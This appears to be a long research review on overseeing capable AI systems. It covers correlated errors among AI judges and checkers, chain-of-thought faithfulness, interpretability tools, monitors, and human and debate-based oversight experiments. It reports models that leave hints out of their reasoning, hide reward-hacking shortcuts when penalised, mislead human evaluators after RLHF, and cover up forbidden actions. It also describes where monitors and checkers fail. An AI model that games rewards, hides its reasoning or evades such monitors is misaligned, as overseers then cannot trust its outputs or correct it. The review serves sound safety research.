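Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with four exams. They treated 21 language models as a class of students and fitted a standard formula from educational testing to the results:

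P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit above it succeeds 73% of the time. Questions that fewer models solve get a higher β. The researchers then compared the order of difficulty for models with the order for students.

| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Hardest third for students that at least 90% of models solved |
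|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, 75.6% of the questions were solved by nearly all the models. The share was about 78% for the two thirds that students found easier and 70.4% for the hardest third, so knowing that students struggle with a question hardly helps to predict whether models will. The correlation is low partly because the models failed so few questions. Very broad recall of medicine or having seen the questions in training could explain why the models found them easy, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

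The opposite mismatch was rare. In any exam, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. This is reassuring about ordinary exam questions, but a figure for a group of models can hide the odd failures of a single model. KataGo's weakness also appeared only in positions that rarely occur in normal play.

People and a model can also find the same skills hard but fail on different questions. For that reason, *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), which compares human and AI annotators of language, tests agreement on skill difficulty separately from agreement on individual questions. An overseer who knows only that both struggle with a skill such as irony cannot infer that a person would catch the model's misreading of a particular sentence.

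Models are not good at judging what people find hard, either. Li, Chen and colleagues gave models questions with their answers and asked how difficult each would be for students. The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the true difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the advanced models tended to overrate the students. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 also underestimated difficulty on a reading and writing test. A system that used such estimates to choose which cases need a person's attention would send people too few of the cases they find hard.

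In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, asking a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. But averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates over several such roles raised their correlation from 0.34 to 0.47.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had more success by simulating whole classes. They asked ten openly available models to answer 631 American school mathematics questions as students of four ability levels, then counted how many simulated students got each question right. The best correlations with real students' results were 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the school grade. Google's Gemma models were worse at mathematics than most of the others but made better simulated students.

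Acquaye and colleagues suggest that strong models have trouble reproducing realistic mistakes. Weakness alone cannot explain the results, because a Llama model that solved 81% of the questions reached a correlation of only 0.44 for the middle grade, while a Gemma model that solved 83% reached 0.72.

### Ability profiles

A profile of separate abilities would help an overseer more than a single score or a human ranking of difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) build such profiles by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, which start at 0 for no demand and can go above 5. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized a common one. The last measures how much work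 a question involves, because doing ten easy sums gives more chances for error than doing one but takes no more skill. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions. For example, in a classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

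A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts that the model will fail because its second ability is too low.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds. A profile can therefore distinguish two models that reach the same total score in different ways, like the pair in the earlier example of recall and inference.

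To test how well the profiles predict performance, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from the demand ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a language model they trained to make the same prediction from the question's text. Both had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. On entirely new tasks, the simple program's AUC was 0.81 and the language model's was 0.79. On new benchmarks, the simple program's AUC fell to 0.75, but the language model did much worse. The simple program's predicted chances of success were also close to the true rates, with an average error of about 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

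The advantage on new tasks is small, but the ratings also give an explanation, and the program took seconds to train instead of hundreds of hours. For an overseer, the score on new benchmarks matters most, because real work rarely resembles the questions a model has already answered. There the AUC fell most for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, which are the closest to the systems people use now. Zhou and colleagues think more varied and difficult questions would help. Some scales also had little data; for example, only about 300 questions tested the understanding of other minds.

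More fundamentally, the scales cover only abilities that people have already named, so a profile can miss a superhuman subskill entirely. For example, none of the scales would capture a network's ability to detect a patient's race from an X-ray.

The original scales do not show how a model compares with people, either. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) sets a question's level at −log p, where p is the share of the world's population that could answer it. In base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer would be at level 2. The available human results come from particular groups, such as students, so the method uses a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. This is a weakness because models are poor at judging what people find difficult.

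### Mistakes that models share

Models now mark other models' answers, label their training data and monitor their behaviour, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

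Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Ordinary error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so they developed a measure that distinguishes them. It multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option, adds up the products, and corrects for chance as κ does.

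Both studies may overstate the similarity. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people probably tend to choose the same ones too, but neither comparison has a human baseline. Also, when the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, questions with wrong keys make up a growing share of those they appear to get wrong, so faulty answer keys could account for some of the trend.

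Shared mistakes predictably raise the score a judge gives a model. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of questions marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. The model it is marking is right on 60%. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge gives the model 55 + 9 = 64%, four points too high. If they chose the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions, the score would be 60%, which is correct.

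Kim and colleagues found that the judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It scored more accurate models too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong when it was mistaken itself. A less capable judge can therefore miss both a superhuman ability and a fault it shares with the model.

Goel and colleagues measured how much nine AI judges favored models similar to themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, and the judges marked the written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Good models also tend to resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the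 researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the two differed more, probably because the weaker model had learned some things that the stronger one had not.

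### One model checking another

A checker fails completely when it accepts the same false claim as the model it is checking, because nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, false agreement occurs on

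p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

of the false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5% and no correlation, both accept 0.5% of them. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 2.5%, five times as much, though neither model has become less accurate. The most it could be is 5%, if the better model's errors all coincide with the other's.

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company's family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false claims, using linear probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another family may be less accurate, which cancels out the benefit of making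 different mistakes. False agreement rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would do better to measure particular pairs than to rely on the companies' names.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detected some of it without that knowledge by giving models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both also accept the true claim. These contradictions expose six of the ten shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

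Using contradictions to detect errors that two models share gives only a minimum error rate, which can be far too low. At one setting, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, but the contradictions proved only 11% false. A detector trained on known shared errors had an AUC of 0.82 on similar claims but only about 0.65 on new kinds of claims.

Running the same model again is a poorer check on its answers than using a different model, but the difference can be small. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), vision-language models repeated 64% to 83% of their errors when they did a clicking task a second time. In one comparison, a second run of GPT-6.1 caught 6 of its 23 errors, and a different model that accepted the same share of answers caught 9. Larger panels of models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading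 AI judges supplied only about as much independent information as two.

An AI checker may still detect things that a person cannot. A network that can read faint patterns in an X-ray might detect a disease that both another network and the radiologist missed. But if the two networks learned from the same archive, both may also have learned to treat a hospital's markings as a sign of pneumonia. The checker will then approve a mistake that a radiologist who knows what the markings are would reject.

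The formula shows that a less accurate person can be a better checker than an AI if the person's errors are less correlated with the model's. Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims. An AI checker with the same error rate, and a correlation of 0.4 with the model's errors, lets 4.6% of false claims through. A person who accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the model's, lets 3.2% through. If the person accepts every claim because the claims depend on something they cannot perceive, the full 10% get through. These rates are invented and could be replaced with measurements from experiments with human judges.

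## Evidence from inside models and from their written reasoning

A person who cannot judge a model's claim may still be able to judge how the model reached it. The model's written explanation is easy to read but may be inaccurate. Researchers can also examine the activity inside the model, which is hard to interpret but does not depend on what the model writes about itself. They have compared the two for a simple addition problem.

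### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Two calculations ran side by side:

- One worked with rough sizes. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and put the sum near 92.
- The other used only the last digits. One number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum had to end in 5.

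The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. A rough estimate is enough, because any number from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two calculations as before.

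Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learns to add separately, as training adjusts the network until its answers are right, and this process doesn't produce a description of the method. The explanation therefore described well how people add. It was not necessarily a lie, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the model could have described its real method.

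The method isn't superhuman either. People can estimate a sum and work out its last digit separately, and many, like the model, know the one-digit sums by heart. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the model is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange, and this could mislead an overseer even here. Someone who believed the explanation would expect mistakes mainly in sums that need a carry, and would trust the model on 32 + 47, which doesn't. But a poor estimate could lead to a wrong answer whether or not the sum needs a carry.

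### Changing the calculation

Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model out of 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced other features and the answer. Because the replacement copies the original model imperfectly, the map is only a hypothesis about the original. They tested it by changing features inside the original model and checking whether the output changed as the map predicted.

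In the most convincing test for addition, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, with no sum written out. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year should be 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998, which ends in the digit the account predicted. This is stronger evidence than getting a wrong answer after suppressing the feature, which would show only that the feature mattered.

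The same kind of test can separate inference from recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside that step, so a single correct answer can evidently draw on both inference and recall.

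Two medical examples show how this could help an overseer and how it might fall short. In one, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model suggested asking about vision problems. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which is relevant to gallbladder disease. In the other example, a man was tired, short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a tidy clinical rationale. But inside the model, the features for a heart attack and related conditions received only weak input from any of his symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had really weighed one diagnosis against another, which a doctor would want to know.

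The researchers acknowledge that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from that quarter. Even those examples reveal only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of the checks cannot fail, because the procedure holds early parts of the network at fixed values, which guarantees that certain effects match the map. Changes in the final answer, such as 1995 turning into 1998, are not guaranteed in this way, and the researchers give them the most weight.

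Researchers have also failed to find the school method in other models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined a Llama model with eight billion parameters and found a small set of neurons that each applied a simple rule, such as responding when a number fell in a certain range. Together these rules usually produced the right answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models represented numbers partly as positions on circles. If a full turn stands for 10, a number's position on the circle depends only on its last digit, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

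Both teams supported their accounts with interventions, but one account describes a collection of rules and the other a geometric structure. The accounts may differ because the teams studied different models, but both could also fit a single network at different levels of detail. An intervention can show that a component plays the role an account gives it, but not that the account is the only one that fits or that it covers everything the network does.

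### Hints that models leave out

Few overseers can trace a model's features, so most would read its chain of thought instead. Researchers test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer by planting an influence themselves.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the biases that affect their answers. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a multiple-choice question after several solved examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

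Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it, or an answer hidden in the file's metadata.
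3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought says that the hint played a part.

Some answers would have switched without the hint, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose 40% of answers to four-option questions switch to the hinted option, and 4% switch to one of the two other options the model had not first chosen, or about 2% for each. The hinted option would probably also have gained about 2% without the hint, so the hint explains about 38 of every 40 switches to that option.

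When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Some hints were presented as answers the model had gained unauthorized access to, which an overseer would particularly want to know about. Claude acknowledged using these 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, models learned in training to exploit planted hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in most settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

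At these rates, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. If a model relies on a hint in 40 of 100 answers and mentions it in a quarter of those, 90 chains of thought won't mention the hint, but the model will have relied on it in 30 of them. Seeing no mention should therefore lower an overseer's estimate of the probability that the model used the hint only from 40% to 33%.

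Nobody gave people the same test, so the experiments on models do not show that models are worse than people at reporting what influenced them. People also leave out influences. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. The experiments on models also do not show that the models set out to hide anything. A hint might change an answer without leaving anything for the model to report, or the model might omit it as too minor to mention.

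*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own summary of its 2025 work, describes a mathematical problem in which a hint led Claude 3.5 Haiku to settle on the final number first and then find steps that led to it. An overseer who checked the steps one by one would see a derivation, even though the model had worked backwards. This failure is more troubling than failing to mention a hint, because reading more carefully would not help unless one of the steps was also visibly wrong.

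### Tasks that need written steps

A model can copy a planted answer, such as the professor's choice, without writing anything down, so it doesn't need a chain of thought. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. When the clue was too complicated to use without writing the steps down, the models almost always wrote them down, so a reader could see what they were doing. An AI reader could also usually detect that a model had used a clue when the model did not mention it in its chain of thought.

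The reply depends on distinguishing two uses of written reasoning. Sometimes the model comments on an answer it could have given at once, as with 36 + 59. At other times it needs the written steps to reach the answer, as a person might when multiplying two long numbers on paper. Overseers mostly worry about complicated plans, which are more likely to need written steps, so METR has a good argument that the hint experiments make monitoring look less promising than it is. GPT-5.2's chain of thought in the leaked programming task was informative because it revealed that the model was drawing on memory.

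But the argument applies less well to superhuman subskills than to plans, because many of the abilities in earlier sections need no written steps. A network detects race in an X-ray without writing anything, and a language model may place a writer in Melbourne as soon as it reads "hook turn". A chain of thought that follows is then commentary on a conclusion the model has already reached, and it can be persuasive, as the invented descriptions of missing images were.

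The range of tasks that need written steps is also shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that overseers can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. A task that worked for METR's kind of test with one model may not work with the next, so researchers have to check which problems each new model can solve without writing.

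The CoTControl benchmark measures how well a model can control what it writes while it reasons. A model that can keep certain topics out of its chain of thought on request could also keep out evidence of a shortcut. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on CoTControl than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. The score shows that the model has this ability, but not that it tends to use it.

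### A penalty on written reasoning

The obvious response to a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought is to penalize the model for it in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The run did not contribute to any released model.

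According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common over the same period. The drop in open discussion of shortcuts is therefore not evidence of success by itself, especially since the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

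If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, it increased by 26%, a larger change than the shares alone suggest.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts left out of the model's written reasoning quadrupled, while the number included fell by only about a tenth. Suspicious words must therefore have become less common even in reasoning that still included a shortcut. An overseer who searched for those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by three fifths, when they had risen by about a quarter.

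Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so this could happen without the model intending to deceive. Attempts that took a shortcut and discussed it lost points, so attempts that took the same shortcut without discussing it became more common. In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Two runs are not many, but the result agrees with a deliberate experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, in which a model under a similar penalty kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write while reasoning.

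Google could count the silent shortcuts only because it could recognize them from the solutions themselves. If a shortcut relied on a cue that people cannot perceive, the solution might look normal too, and the count would leave it out.

### Reading internal activity

Internal monitoring tries to detect what a model does not write down. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which researchers have also used to detect evaluation awareness. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it with little enough computation to run while a model works. A probe can show that a model's internal activity differs when it cheats, but it can't establish the title's claim that the model knows, because the difference could also reflect the kind of task or the look of the code. Goodfire sells interpretability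 tools, so independent tests would be welcome.

Probes generally need labelled examples of what they detect. This makes them harder to use for finding an unknown ability, because someone must recognize the ability before labelling examples of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid labels by choosing single neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

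Other tools do not require the overseer to name the target in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed one that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it writes them. They found that models can report on, and reason flexibly with, only a small part of their internal activity, and that much more of their processing is automatic. If the last-digit calculation is automatic, that would explain why Claude could not describe how it added 36 and 59. A monitor of this kind could then miss the calculation, along with any cue or memorized answer that works in the same way.

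Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The new version groups similar patterns of activity and discards groups that give poor readings.

A more ambitious tool describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of a list of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly.

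During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions sometimes indicated that the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although the model wrote nothing about it. Agents with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, in some cases without access to its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truth. A false detail isn't penalized if the second copy ignores it, and the two copies could in principle come to use phrases in a way that a human reader would misunderstand.

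The method comes close to the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted, but it has the same difficulty with anything people have no words for. It is easy to write that a user is probably a nurse, but less clear how to describe the pattern by which a network recognizes race in an X-ray. In such a case, the second copy might reconstruct the activity poorly, which would at least be a sign to the overseer that the description had left something out.

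Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real, and it will miss ten harmful actions. Such a monitor is useful for deciding which actions to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for blocking actions automatically or declaring a model safe.

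The leading research teams have turned to this kind of practical work. Google DeepMind's group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic over the previous year. The team had long aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts, as in the study of addition, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalize.

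Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. Written reasoning may become less informative as models do more without it. Models have also already misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Anthropic now checks models in use with monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they supplement the monitoring of outputs and written reasoning, though they may one day have to replace it.

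## Experiments with human and AI overseers

Tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable, so oversight depends largely on people or weaker AI systems judging what a stronger system produces. Researchers call the problem of making this work scalable oversight. Few systems yet outperform every expert, and experimenters need to know the right answers, so they usually handicap the judge instead of testing a superhuman system. The judge may be worse at the task overall, lack information that the system has, or lack a single subskill such as fast reading. If an oversight method works for one of these gaps, that is weak evidence that it will work for the others.

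### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do a task they could not do well alone, and the experts only check the results at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, either from MMLU or about short stories from the QuALITY collection. The stories were about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read a story properly.

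| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On average, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but the averages leave out one of the five participants in each group. One had scored 84% on MMLU without help, and the other had scored 89% on the stories within the time limit. Bowman and colleagues describe them as unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading, and excluded them because the experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply. The model's advantage over the remaining participants was therefore mostly in knowledge on MMLU and in reading speed on the stories.

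On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they learned to ask it for quotations and look them up. They saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not. However, their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. On the MMLU questions where their weighted vote was most confident, 19% of the answers were still wrong.

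### Training on human approval

Developers also use people's judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, training may reward answers for looking right, whether or not they are.

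Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a QuALITY story, with the story in front of them. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

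| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of answers about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that students tended to write. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's faulty program for the same problem had passed 58.3%.

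*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found major bugs in the code for these experiments. In the reading task, the model that predicted ratings never saw the story, so it could reward answers for sounding right but couldn't check them against the text. The model in training saw only the start of each story, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases.

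Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full text made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot have been the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings.

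The criticism does not change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after training. But it undermines the conclusion that ordinary training would have the same effect, because the model in the reading task could seldom earn approval by being right. The experiment is better evidence about the narrower case where whoever gives the reward never receives the information that settles a question. An overseer who cannot perceive a cue is in that position, though the comparison is imperfect because a system with a superhuman subskill would have the information, unlike the model in this experiment.

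### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model read a QuALITY story and argue for different answers to a question, one right and one wrong. The judge, a person or another model, saw the debate but not the story. For comparison, they also ran consultancies, in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

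| What the judge received | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate made up much of the difference. The AI judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Persuasive models may therefore do less harm when an equally persuasive opponent can answer them.

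Quotations were important to this success. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. In a separate test, the AI judge did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. It did best when debaters could only quote, because being able to argue at all helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

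The judge could not see the evidence behind an answer, much like an overseer who cannot see the cue a model used. But the judge could have understood the story, so a quotation from it provided usable evidence. A model that recognizes a patient's race in an X-ray has nothing comparable to show a radiologist. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges lacked only information, and that future models may have knowledge they cannot easily cite. The results are encouraging for long-context recall, where a system finds a sentence among a million words and a person can then check it. They offer little help with cues that people cannot perceive, or with eliciting latent knowledge that cannot be expressed in human terms.

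### Debate when the judge can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI judges assess a stronger model's solutions to programming tasks and abstract puzzles. The judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they lacked ability, not information. The stronger model defended its solution, and the same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed.

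In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the defence. The scores give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

Skill at telling right solutions from wrong ones predicted where debate would help, but the judge's overall ability did not. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest measuring the critic's and judge's skill at checking before relying on debate,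 because general scores may not show which critics can help which judges. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first comment, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

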